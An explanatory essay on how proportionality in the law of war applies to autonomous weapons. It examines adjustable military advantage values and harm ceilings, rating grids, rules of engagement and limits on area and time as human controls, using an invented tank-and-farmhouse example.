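# Adjustable military advantage values, rules of engagement, and limits on area and time as human controls on autonomous weapons

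## What does proportionality require of someone who sends out an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Better sensors and software now make such weapons usable against more kinds of target and in more kinds of place. These new uses raise questions about proportionality, the rule in the law of war that prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Applying the rule requires a judgment about a particular attack, but a commander who launches an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit or when, and a target's military value can change within hours. Proposals for keeping the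 judgment under human control include letting people set and adjust the value of targets, writing rules of engagement for the weapon, and limiting the area and time in which it operates.

### Which weapons are autonomous

No single definition of an autonomous weapon has legal force, but the main ones are similar. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) quotes definitions from the US Department of Defense, the chair of the United Nations expert talks on these weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian body whose mandate includes promoting the law of war. All three describe a weapon that, once activated, selects and strikes targets without human intervention.

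According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person first activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed or radio signals, for example. The weapon strikes when the readings match a stored "target profile", a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a military vehicle. The person has chosen a type of target, a place and a period, but what the weapon detects there determines which specific target it strikes, and exactly when and where. A missile that homes in on a tank a gunner has already picked is not autonomous in this sense, and neither is software that recommends targets for people to approve.

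The best-known defensive example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed to shoot down missiles and aircraft close to a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. According to Sari, the gun searches for targets, detects them, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement. Crews usually supervise guns of this kind and can stop them.

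The Israeli-made Harpy is a loitering munition that works over land. Before launch, its crew programmes it to fly to a chosen area, where it circles and compares any radar emission it detects with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives into the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar shuts down before impact. The crew need not know where any radar is, or whether the area contains one. One account that Sari cites puts the Harpy's search time at two and a half hours and its range at more than 300 miles.

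The Phalanx and the Harpy both select their own targets, but the crew of a ship at sea can predict with some confidence what the Phalanx will fire at and who will be nearby. The Harpy's crew has to predict the same things without seeing the area or knowing when an attack would happen.

### The rule and its three steps

No treaty regulates autonomous weapons as a class, but international humanitarian law, the general law of war, applies to them as it does to any other weapon. UN talks ended in November 2026 with no firm commitment to new rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

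The main text on proportionality is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or property damage, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) places a personal duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack to refrain from launching one that would break this prohibition. Article 57(2)(b) applies after that decision too, and requires people to call off or suspend the attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

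The British military manual, which Sari quotes, assigns responsibility for precautions to everyone from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. The test is whether the person has any discretion in how to carry out the attack. Someone who chooses where and when to release a Harpy clearly has such discretion.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could foresee beforehand. An attack may therefore have been unlawful even if it killed nobody, or lawful even if it killed many people, provided nobody could reasonably have expected them to be there. Lawyers usually apply the standard of a reasonable commander, asking what a reasonable person would have concluded in the commander's position with the information available at the time. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian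 Law*, report the common view that commanders must decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them, but need not be certain. International judges have reasoned similarly about whether a target was military. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeals chamber asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed in the circumstances with the information available.

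An attacker must do everything feasible to find out what an attack is likely to do, and good faith does not excuse a commander for not knowing something they could have found out. With an autonomous weapon, this duty includes finding out about the weapon itself. Bruun and colleagues brought 27 legal experts together in Stockholm in November 2022 and asked what a user needs to know. The experts listed what kinds of people and objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation, what determines whether and when it strikes, which features of the surroundings could affect how it works, how the user can still intervene, which facts bear on whether the attack is lawful, and the risk of malfunction or mistaken identity. They did not settle how much uncertainty the user may tolerate. Some states and experts speak of being "reasonably certain" of the weapon's effects and others of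 "sufficient assurance", but neither phrase gives a user much guidance on, for example, a weapon that will search a valley overnight.

The judgment itself has three steps, and an autonomous weapon disturbs each of them differently.

To estimate civilian harm, the attacker forecasts deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. The forecast has to include indirect effects, such as the loss of clean water after a strike cuts the power to a pumping station. According to the ICRC, these effects count however late or far away they occur, so long as the attacker could reasonably foresee them. Armed forces use a procedure called collateral damage estimation to predict the civilian harm from a particular strike. The forecast depends on exactly where and when the weapon strikes, because a street that is empty at four in the morning may be full at eight.

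The attacker must assess the military advantage expected from the strike, which has to be "concrete and direct". The ICRC reads this to mean that the gain must be substantial and relatively close, and that speculative benefits do not count. States have long disagreed about how broadly to assess the advantage. Several, including Britain, France, Germany and the United States, hold that it comes from the attack considered as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. This matters for weapons that strike more than once. A force that sends loitering munitions against a set of radars to open a hole in the enemy's air defences may judge each strike in light of that larger purpose. If the strikes have no such connection, each must offer enough advantage on its own. The ICRC adds that an attack "as a whole" must still be a finite event with defined limits, so a commander cannot treat everything a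 weapon does in a month as one attack and use the advantage from some strikes to justify the civilian harm from others.

The attacker then judges whether the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The treaty gives no scale for this comparison. It neither forbids all civilian harm nor permits a fixed amount, so heavy harm can be lawful if the advantage is great, and lighter harm can be unlawful if the advantage is slight.

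Whether a strike is proportionate can change from day to day, even when the target and the expected harm to civilians stay the same. Suppose a tank stands beside a farmhouse where a family of five is sheltering, and any strike on the tank would probably kill them. On Monday the tank is at the head of a column that will assault a town at dawn, and destroying it would probably delay the assault long enough for the defenders to bring up reinforcements. By Thursday the assault has failed, and the column has pulled back and left the tank behind without fuel. The tank is still a military target, and the family is still in the farmhouse. Yet a reasonable commander might approve the strike on Monday and refuse it on Thursday, because destroying the tank would now gain almost nothing. If a fuel truck is on its way on Friday, the military advantage of destroying the tank rises again.

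The ICRC points out that the wider military situation affects the advantage an attacker can expect from destroying identical objects. This is difficult for an autonomous weapon to account for, because its target profile records what a tank looks like to a sensor. The tank looks much the same from one day to the next, even when the enemy's plan, the state of the front and the attacker's own needs have changed, and a weapon circling overhead will normally have no sensor that can detect these changes.

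### Distinction and precautions

Proportionality is one of three rules governing attacks that people often confuse. The rule of distinction comes first. It requires an attacker to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the military targets. No military advantage makes it lawful to aim at a family in a farmhouse. Proportionality covers the harm the family may suffer when the attacker aims at a tank nearby.

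Time also complicates distinction, because some objects are military targets only temporarily. A civilian vehicle that soldiers requisition to reach the front is a target while they are using it and generally not afterwards. A weapon sent to attack utility trucks full of soldiers may instead find similar trucks full of fleeing families. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, whose status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. This would remove much of the difficulty with distinction but would do much less for proportionality, because the military value of a target like the tank by the farmhouse can collapse within a week even though the tank remains military by nature.

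Even when an attack would be proportionate, the attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian harm or at least reduce it. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking military needs into account. On Monday, then, the commander who has concluded that the strike is proportionate must still consider whether a smaller warhead would destroy the tank and leave the house standing, whether the strike can wait until the tank moves off, and whether someone could warn the family without losing the target. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

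The duty of precaution applies to the choice of an autonomous weapon because it is a choice about the means of attack. In the ICRC's view, a commander cannot meet this duty merely by pointing to a built-in safeguard, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, and is not excused because the weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene. If another weapon would let a person call off the strike and is feasible to use, the law may require the commander to use it instead.

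### The gap between judgment and strike

Most weapons take effect some time after the decision to use them. A shell is in the air for seconds or minutes, and the gunner usually knows where it will land. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) classes autonomous weapons as time-delay weapons because this interval can be substantial. The user of an autonomous weapon also may not know which object will set off the strike, or where.

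In the tank example, a commander might launch a loitering munition on Monday evening to search the valley for armour through the night, judging that any tank it finds will be part of the coming assault. The enemy calls off the assault at midnight. At two in the morning, the weapon finds the tank beside the farmhouse and attacks it, killing the family. The commander's judgment was sound at launch and the weapon worked as designed, but destroying the tank no longer mattered. Civilians may also have moved into the valley since dusk, which would make the estimate of harm wrong as well.

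Boulanin and colleagues treat it as an open question how long a judgment made at launch remains valid, and whether the user must make a fresh assessment once the weapon is active. They found that the prevailing view among states is that the answer depends on the surroundings. A commander can judge further ahead in a static or controlled area with no civilians. The judgment must be made closer to the use of force the more changeable the area is and the more likely civilians are to be present. This is sensible, but it doesn't give an officer filling in a launch order a specific limit in minutes or hours.

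The ICRC takes the stricter view that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since no human takes part after that, and that the legal judgment must therefore be complete by then. The user must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. Read literally, this makes the decision to launch depend on the worst strike the commander can foresee, which would be one on the least valuable tank next to the most crowded house. Few launches into an inhabited valley would pass this test. The ICRC accepts this, and says that such a judgment is possible only under strict constraints.

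Sari thinks this gets the law wrong, because nobody can weigh harm against advantage without knowing what the target is, what it does, where it is and what surrounds it. Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule is not engaged until someone or something has chosen the actual target, which with an autonomous weapon happens after activation. The commander remains bound by the rule but cannot finish applying it at launch. Sari sees three options, each with a drawback. The weapon can send what its sensors detect back to people who make the assessment, which slows the attack. The weapon can make the assessment itself, but nearly everyone Sari surveys thinks current systems cannot do this. Or its programmers can make it break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the assessment but rules out many attacks that the law would allow.

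The objection is strong where circumstances vary a great deal. It is weaker for a ship's gun on the open sea, where the crew can foresee that no civilians will be near any incoming missile, and so can judge proportionality for all the missiles at once. A judgment about a whole class of strikes seems workable when the strikes are similar enough. Strikes in the valley are not, and whether one is good or bad may depend on events after launch.

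The duty to cancel or suspend an attack should cover such cases, but it applies when a problem "becomes apparent", and few problems will if nobody is watching. Boulanin and colleagues report disagreement over what this duty implies. Some states and experts infer that a person must supervise the weapon and be able to call it off. Others reply that only feasible precautions are required, and that a duty of constant supervision could outlaw ordinary "fire and forget" missiles, which nobody can recall after launch. The comparison somewhat understates the problem with autonomous weapons, since the person who fires such a missile has usually picked the target and the flight is short. The disagreement is part of a wider dispute over how much control humans must keep, and whether they can exercise it in advance.

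A commander who wants to close the gap can try to keep the judgment current while the weapon is in the air, or can narrow the range of strikes that the judgment has to cover. The controls that people have proposed do one or the other, and sometimes both:

- A **military advantage value** is a rating that a human gives a target or type of target to show how much its destruction is worth at that moment; it determines a **harm ceiling**, the most expected civilian harm the weapon may accept without asking a human, and people raise or lower this **sliding scale** as the battle changes.
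- **Rules of engagement** are orders stating when, where, against whom and on whose authority force may be used, and they can include **referral**, the weapon's duty to stop and ask a human when a set condition is met.
- **Area and time limits** bound where the weapon may attack and for how long it stays active, which leaves less room for the world to change after launch.

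## How would adjustable military advantage values work?

The idea of giving a weapon values that a human has assigned to its targets came from a dispute over whether to ban autonomous weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban and argued that nobody could program a robot to reproduce the judgment that proportionality requires. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, replied in three articles over the next six months. They agreed that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well soon, but thought a person could make the assessment in advance and give the weapon the result.

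The term "sliding scale" comes from the earliest of these articles, *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Thurnher, 2013). Thurnher observed that a target's military value can change rapidly and suggested that operators might develop "sliding scale-type mechanisms" to keep giving the weapon a current value, but did not say how these would work. Schmitt sketched a version in February 2013, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, and Schmitt and Thurnher published a revised version together in May.

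### Setting the ceiling and moving it

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) divides the work between the weapon and a person. The weapon estimates civilian harm. Schmitt and Thurnher see no great obstacle to this, because collateral damage estimation already uses objective data, such as the precision and blast of the munition, the likelihood that civilians are in nearby buildings, and what those buildings are made of. Armed forces use the estimate to decide how senior an officer must approve a strike. That officer then weighs the harm against the military advantage. Under the proposal, this weighing would happen earlier.

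A person first decides how much civilian harm, called X in the article, would generally be proportionate to destroying a tank. The weapon stores X as its base ceiling and does not attack a tank if it estimates that the attack would cause more harm than that. Other types of target can have their own ceilings. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that choosing X would be very subjective. They answer that proportionality always leaves a broad margin of judgment, and that the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not surgically precise.

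No single figure suits every tank on every day, so they require the ceiling to be either very conservative or adjustable. They say a conservative value of one civilian death per enemy tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. If the fighting dies down until destroying a tank no longer justifies any civilian death, the commander should not use a weapon with a fixed ceiling.

Schmitt's earlier version was stricter, requiring a very conservative base ceiling that human operators could adjust for the phase of the conflict and the area of operations. The joint article accepts a weapon with a fixed ceiling and relies on the commander not to launch it at the wrong time, which doesn't help once the weapon is in the air. For the loitering munition that searches a valley overnight, a ceiling of one would have spared the family of five in the farmhouse. But after the enemy called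 off the assault at midnight, that ceiling would still have allowed the weapon to kill a shepherd asleep beside another tank, although destroying that tank no longer mattered.

Operators can set an adjustable ceiling on civilian harm just before launch to fit the current situation. They can also reprogram it remotely while the weapon is searching for targets, if they learn of a change and can send the correction in time. Schmitt and Thurnher expect that algorithms will eventually let the weapon itself adjust the base figure in response to variables that people have specified. For example, a weapon that finds a concentration of tanks could accept more civilian harm per tank than it would for a lone tank, because massed tanks pose a greater threat. It could also raise or lower the ceiling depending on whether a tank is heading towards the front or away from it.

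These two adjustments are harder to program than they sound. Suppose the ceiling is one expected death for a lone tank and two for each tank in a group of ten. The limit for destroying the whole group would then be 20 expected deaths, compared with ten for ten separate tanks. But once nine are destroyed, the last is a lone tank, so the weapon has to recount after every strike. It may also misidentify one real tank among nine inflatable decoys as a group of ten. A tank driving away from the front may be retreating or on its way to attack somewhere else.

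A weapon that wrongly lowers its own ceiling loses a target, but one that wrongly raises it may kill people its commander meant to protect. A more cautious design would let the software lower the ceiling by itself but leave every increase to a human.

In Schmitt and Thurnher's view, the people who launch the weapon, program it or revise its settings remain fully responsible for proportionality, whichever method they use. A stored ceiling is no defence for an operator who approves munitions too imprecise for a city if excessive civilian harm was reasonably likely to follow.

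### Two judgments in one number

To value a tank at one civilian, somebody has to judge how much destroying the tank would help and how much civilian harm that help can justify. In Thurnher's article, operators send the weapon a military advantage value, which leaves open how the weapon converts this value into a limit on harm. In the joint article, the limit is set directly.

Rating a target and converting that rating into a harm ceiling require different knowledge. The rating depends on where the enemy is heading, what reserves it has and what the attacker plans to do next. All of these can change within an hour, and an operations staff is best placed to follow them. The conversion is a legal and moral judgment about how much civilian harm a given military gain can justify. That judgment should not depend on how the battle is going, so commanders and their lawyers can settle it beforehand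 and leave it unchanged.

Separating the judgments also makes them easier to check. Suppose an operator doubles the ceiling for tanks one night. If the system records only ceilings, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator had learned of an approaching assault or had become more willing to accept civilian deaths. If operators can change only the rating, each change is a claim about the battle, which the investigator can compare with that night's intelligence reports. A frightened or dishonest operator could still inflate the rating, but would have to misstate a fact to do so.

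Critics dispute whether numbers can express either judgment. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between targeting law, which is relatively indeterminate, and AI, which needs clear parameters. A weapon with a stored ceiling needs such parameters even if the judgment behind them is rough.

### The decision rule

The proposal can be written as a short rule. Let V(k, t) be the military advantage value that a human gives to targets of type k at time t, and let g be the agreed conversion from values to ceilings. The harm ceiling C is then:

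C(k, t) = g(V(k, t))

If H is the civilian harm that the weapon expects from a particular strike, the rule is:

Attack without referral only if H ≤ C(k, t)

V changes with the battle, while g stays the same. H depends on the place and moment, so the weapon has to estimate it again for every strike. The treaty counts injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths, so H must either combine all three on one scale or have a separate ceiling for each. If H is above the ceiling, the weapon must ask a human, or call off the strike if it cannot reach one. The strike may still be lawful, because a person who knows more about this tank might judge that destroying it is worth the harm.

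Under this rule, the commander no longer has to foresee at launch every house that might stand beside every tank. The commander only has to judge that harm up to the ceiling would be acceptable for the least valuable tank the weapon is likely to meet, and that the weapon's estimates of harm are reliable. The second judgment is as important as the first, because a weapon that mistakes an occupied house for an empty one will underestimate H and attack even if the actual harm would exceed the ceiling.

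A weapon must pass this test to attack without referral, but the target must also be lawful and the attacker must take all feasible precautions. Suppose the ceiling is one expected death and the weapon estimates 0.8. If the weapon could wait 20 minutes for a farm cart to pass and reduce the estimate to 0.1 without losing the tank, attacking at once would breach the duty of precaution, even though 0.8 is below the ceiling. Software could take some of these precautions by comparing the available munitions and angles of attack and choosing the combination that destroys the target with the least harm.

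Some precautions don't depend on the value of H or C, or on anything else the weapon can compare. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker wants to cut the power to an enemy headquarters. If hitting the transmission lines would work as well as hitting the substations and would endanger fewer civilians, the attacker must not send an autonomous weapon against the substations. They also say that a commander may have to scout the area first with a drone, if this is feasible and would make targets easier to identify. And if a weapon under human control would cause less civilian harm, with no loss of effectiveness and no significant risk to its operator, the law forbids using the autonomous one.

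### The rule in a changing battle

The tank column in the valley illustrates how the rule would work. The numbers below are invented and, for simplicity, cover only deaths.

A staff rates each type of target from 0 to 4. Before the battle, the commander and the lawyers agree that a rating of 0 justifies no expected civilian deaths, a rating of 1 justifies 0.1, a rating of 2 justifies 0.5, a rating of 3 justifies 1, and a rating of 4 justifies 3. On Monday an enemy tank column is about to assault a town, and the staff rates tanks at 3. By Thursday the assault has failed and the tanks are out of fuel, so the staff lowers the rating to 1. On Friday a fuel truck is on its way to them, so the staff raises it to 2.

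The weapon might find a tank in any of three places. In an orchard, with a small chance that a farm worker is nearby, the expected harm from a strike is 0.05 deaths. At a roadside house, it is 0.4 deaths. At the farmhouse, it is 4.5 deaths, because a strike would have a 90% chance of killing each of the five family members.

| Invented example | Rating of a tank | Harm ceiling | Orchard (H = 0.05) | Roadside house (H = 0.4) | Farmhouse (H = 4.5) |
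|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the assault | 3 | 1 | Within ceiling | Within ceiling | Refer |
| Thursday, after the retreat | 1 | 0.1 | Within ceiling | Refer | Refer |
| Friday, fuel on the way | 2 | 0.5 | Within ceiling | Within ceiling | Refer |

The result changes from day to day only for the strike at the roadside house, even though the tank and the house stay the same. If a weapon already in the air does not receive Thursday's lower rating, Monday's ceiling will still apply and the weapon may attack.

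The weapon refers the farmhouse strike to the commander even on Monday, when a reasonable commander might have approved it. This happens because the ceiling has to suit tanks in general, and a tank at the head of the column is worth more than most. If the weapon can reach the commander, the commander can take the tank's higher value into account. If it can't, the attacker loses a strike that the law might have allowed.

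On Friday the tank at the roadside house is within the ceiling, but the attacker may still have to choose another target. If the fuel truck is on an empty stretch of road, destroying it would strand the tanks without endangering anyone. If that would give roughly the same military advantage as destroying the tank, the duty of precaution requires the attacker to strike the truck instead. A staff that followed the battle closely would have raised the truck's rating and set the weapon to look for it first.

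### What 0.4 deaths means

An expected harm of 0.4 deaths at the roadside house could describe very different risks. One person may live there and have a 40% chance of being killed. Or the house may almost certainly be empty, with a 1% chance that forty people are sheltering in the cellar and would all die. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 0.4 in both cases, so either strike would be within the ceiling on both Monday and Friday.

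Other ways of summarising the risk give different results:

| Measure of harm | 40% chance of one death | 1% chance of forty deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Most likely number of deaths | 0 | 0 |
| Number not exceeded in 95% of cases | 1 | 0 |
| Number not exceeded in 99.5% of cases | 1 | 40 |
| Worst case | 1 | 40 |

A weapon that used the most likely number would count both strikes as harmless, so it could attack even when commanders had set the ceiling at zero. A weapon that used 95% of cases would rate the strike that might kill forty people as safer.

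The averages also do not show how the harm would add up over a campaign. If a force carried out a hundred separate strikes, each with a 40% chance of killing one person, it would usually kill between 30 and 50 people. If each strike instead had a 1% chance of killing forty, there would be a 37% chance that nobody died and a 26% chance that at least eighty people did. A ceiling on each strike does not limit the total in either case, so a commander who wanted to limit it would need a separate rule.

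The law does not specify which measure to use. The treaty refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", which does not obviously mean a statistical average. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, someone who reasonably expects five deaths and unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the rule, as long as five would not have been excessive. The example has only one expected figure, so it does not settle how to judge an attacker who expects five deaths but knows of a small chance of fifty. They also do not say whether a tank valued at one civilian justifies any strike that causes an average of one death, or only a strike that puts no more than one person at risk. A strike that gives each of two people a 10% chance of dying would be allowed under the first reading, because the expected harm is 0.2 deaths, but not under the second, because two people are at risk.

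A ceiling on the worst case would protect civilians more, but almost any strike in an inhabited area could kill many people through some unlikely chain of events, so the weapon would rarely attack. Two ceilings seem better, one on the average and one on the risk of a disaster. The weapon might, for example, have to keep the average below 0.5 and the chance of killing more than five people below one in a thousand. The strike on the house with one resident would pass both tests, while the strike on the house with the cellar would fail the second. The person who sets the ceiling has to know which measure the designers chose.

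### Grids

Some writers prefer categories to exact figures. Wright (2012), in *'Excessive' ambiguity*, proposed a three-by-three grid for human planners and their legal advisers. The commander classes both the anticipated military advantage and the expected civilian harm as marginal, moderate or substantial, in good faith and on the information available. The grid then shows how a reasonable commander should judge the combination:

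| Military advantage | Marginal harm | Moderate harm | Substantial harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Proportionate | Excessive | Clearly excessive |
| Moderate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Excessive |
| Substantial | Proportionate | Proportionate | Disputed |

Wright says that in a counterinsurgency, where an army is trying to win the population's trust, US practice would require commanders to hold back whenever the two ratings are equal.

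People make two separate judgments in the grid. Their rating of the target selects the row, and their verdicts across that row set the ceiling on harm. Wright suggests that armed forces could define the categories of harm in numbers, for example zero to one civilian casualties for marginal harm, two to four for moderate, and five or more for substantial. On these figures, a marginal advantage would justify up to one casualty and a moderate advantage up to four. In a counterinsurgency, a moderate advantage would justify only up to one and a substantial advantage up to four. The categories would need adjusting before a weapon could use them, because an average of 1.5 casualties falls between marginal and moderate.

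Legal authorities disagree about how much civilian harm a substantial military advantage can justify outside a counterinsurgency. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I says that civilian losses should never be extensive, whatever the advantage. An Israeli Supreme Court justice has written that some harm may be too severe for even a very substantial benefit to justify. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare says that a high enough advantage can justify extensive harm. Wright would resolve the doubt in favour of civilians. Despite this disagreement, an officer programming a weapon has to either set a ceiling on civilian harm or instruct the weapon to refer all such cases to a human.

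In Wright's example, whether a strike is proportionate depends on how harm is measured. Thirty-five dug-in soldiers with a tank and four light armoured vehicles are blocking a vital bridge in a city, next to a block of flats that holds between 36 and 72 civilians. An air strike would probably kill or seriously wound between four and nine of the civilians. On the sample figures, four casualties would be moderate harm and five to nine would be substantial. If the commander rates the military advantage as moderate, the strike is proportionate with four casualties but excessive with five or more.

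The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed a finer grid in 2009, with five levels on one side and four on the other. But Zając (2023), in *AWS compliance with the ethical principle of proportionality*, argues that both grids only move the vagueness. Planners must decide what "marginal", "moderate" and "substantial" mean instead of what "excessive" means. This is true, but the grids can still help two officers who disagree about a strike find out whether they disagree about the target's value, the likely harm or the verdict. Adding more levels makes the steps between them smaller but gives the officers no better reason to choose one level over the next.

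### Price tags for military hardware

Zając, a philosopher, writes about the ethics of proportionality and not directly about the law. Zając thinks software could take over one of the three steps in a proportionality judgment, the estimate of harm, and perhaps do it better than people can. The other two steps require a human, who can sometimes complete them hours or even days before the strike. Zając proposes three ways of using autonomous weapons on this basis.

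The simplest approach is for commanders to send the weapons only where there are no civilians, or to forbid any attack that would cause more than negligible civilian harm. The ceiling on civilian harm is then effectively zero, and nobody has to adjust it. Zając thinks this would still allow most naval combat and almost all air-to-air combat, along with some fighting in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones.

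When an important target has civilians nearby, a commander can choose that target and decide beforehand how much harm its destruction would justify. The weapon then only estimates the harm and compares it with that limit. How long the commander's judgment stays valid depends on the target. A railway line that supplies the enemy's front will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a civilian building may stop being key to a defensive position within an hour. Zając sees one advantage over a human pilot, who may underestimate the harm because they want the strike to go ahead. Software would not have that bias, although it may have others. The method is of little use for a weapon that has to find its own targets, because a human must pick the target in advance.

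For those weapons Zając proposes the third method, a "price tag" on military hardware. Commanders and their staffs would decide how much civilian harm the destruction of an enemy tank, artillery piece or air-defence system could justify, and the weapon could not exceed that limit. The value applies to a class of hardware, not to people or buildings. It holds only in a particular sector of the front and for a particular period, and commanders must update it regularly. The method is meant for conventional wars of attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's forces. Where communications are good enough, Zając would instead prefer the weapon to hold back from any attack that would cause more than negligible harm and refer the decision to a human.

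The argument for assigning military advantage values to targets is that some of the advantage of destroying a tank hardly depends on the circumstances. It leaves the enemy with one tank fewer, which is nearly always worth something in a war of attrition. Zając points out that soldiers already reason this way. A tank crew rarely knows how destroying one enemy tank will affect the battle, and fires because the tank is dangerous or because the exchange of losses is favourable.

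Zając's military advantage value is more cautious than Schmitt and Thurnher's ceiling. They would let the weapon accept more harm when it finds a concentration of tanks or detects one moving towards the front. Zając counts only the general advantage of reducing the enemy's equipment and treats any further advantage as zero, because the weapon cannot reliably recognise it. The weapon would therefore tend to undervalue its targets and pass up some strikes that a human would make. Zając allows for more sophisticated rules later, including changes programmed in advance for concentrations of tanks or for the number of targets already destroyed.

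Zając acknowledges exceptions even to the general advantage. Destroying a tank achieves almost nothing if the enemy is about to surrender, if the unit is permanently cut off somewhere unimportant, or if the crew has abandoned the tank. A weapon will often fail to recognise an abandoned tank. Zając replies that people make this mistake too, and that destroying the tank at least prevents the enemy from recovering it. The commander should also allow for such mistakes when deciding how to use the weapon. For example, if staff officers believe that half the tanks in a valley are abandoned wrecks, the military advantage value of a tank there should be well below the usual one. After a retreat the proportion may be much higher, and it may be right to stop using the weapon altogether.

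Other scholars reject military advantage values outright. Daniele Amoroso, a legal scholar, objects that they reduce proportionality to a calculation and prevent a careful estimate of harm, including indirect effects such as the loss of a water supply. Zając replies that water plants, hospitals and power stations rarely change location, so staff can list them in the weapon's memory. They can then forbid attacks nearby, or instruct the weapon to add a large number of deaths to its estimate if a strike would damage one. This would work for known sites, but not for new ones that staff haven't listed, such as a generator a village installed last week.

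Markus Wagner, another critic, writes that nobody can determine beforehand what destroying a radar at a particular moment will be worth. Zając agrees that this is impossible outside the context of a particular war, but thinks it is often possible an hour or several hours before an attack. Otherwise nobody could lawfully fire artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to reach their targets. The comparison shows that a judgment can remain valid for some time after a person makes it, but not that it can last as long as Zając's proposal might require. A shell is in the air for a minute or two, whereas Zając speaks of commanders setting the value of a tank every few days. The tank in the valley lost nearly all its value between Monday and Thursday, and a commander who set that value on Monday might not have reviewed it by then.

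## Can military advantage and civilian harm be compared by numbers?

A harm ceiling ties the value of a target to a number of civilian lives, and many critics of autonomous weapons think no number can do this. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* concluded that fully autonomous robots would be "incapable of meeting international humanitarian law standards", including proportionality. Markus Wagner argues that nobody can know beforehand what destroying a radar will be worth. His objection is partly about missing information, which could be available if the judgment were made later. Another objection would remain even if the commander knew everything about the radar and everyone living near it. Military g
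ain includes ground taken, equipment destroyed and time won, while civilian harm consists of deaths, injuries and ruined homes. No unit measures both, so more data would not determine how many deaths a radar is worth.

Military lawyers mostly accept that military advantage and civilian harm have no common unit of measurement. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a Geneva Centre for Security Policy paper, quotes the jurist Yoram Dinstein, who likens military advantage and civilian casualties to apples and oranges. It also quotes the US *Law of War Manual*'s statement that the comparison is often between "unlike quantities and values". In 2016 the ICRC gathered experts to clarify the proportionality rule, including what makes harm excessive, but according to the same paper they made little progress.

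### Comparing without a common unit

People often compare things that share no unit. A judge can find ten years in prison excessive for stealing a bicycle without a formula for converting the bicycle's value into prison time. Nearly everyone would call it excessive to kill two hundred people to destroy one lorry, and hardly anyone would object to breaking a window to stop an invasion. Michael Schmitt wrote long before the dispute over autonomous weapons that people broadly agree about cases at either extreme, and that the difficulty grows towards the middle.

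To set a harm ceiling, someone must decide where the limit falls within that middle range, but they don't need a common unit for military advantage and civilian harm. In the valley example, the ratings from 0 to 4 only put targets in order. The staff could have used the letters A to E and set the same ceilings.

The objection is therefore weaker than it first appears, but it still partly holds. Neither the law nor the facts about a tank determine whether destroying it justifies one expected civilian death or two. Whoever sets the ceiling has to choose a number, and another reasonable person could choose a different one.

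Some critics also think it wrong for a machine to make the comparison at all, so better numbers would not resolve their objection. Human Rights Watch says in a later report, quoted by Common Dreams, that autonomous weapons "cannot be programmed to give value to human life", and that its concerns about human dignity would remain even if the weapons made no errors.

### Human commanders have no unit either

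Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law requires commanders only to be reasonable, and case law supports them. The international court that tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, two reasonable commanders may disagree. If a commander could lawfully approve a strike that would probably kill one civilian, it is hard to see why programming a weapon with a limit of one civilian death should be unlawful just because another commander might have chosen two.

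But the court was describing a person who judges a particular attack, as a commander does when approving a strike on the tank beside the farmhouse. If an officer instead sets a ceiling for all tanks at six in the evening and the weapon attacks at two in the morning, nobody has considered that tank and that family, so the officer's number has to be reasonable for every strike it might allow.

A number can be reasonable on average and still fail this test. Suppose half the tanks in a valley are important enough to justify two expected civilian deaths each, and the other half justify none. A ceiling set at the average of one death per tank would allow excessive strikes on the unimportant tanks and prevent acceptable strikes on the important ones.

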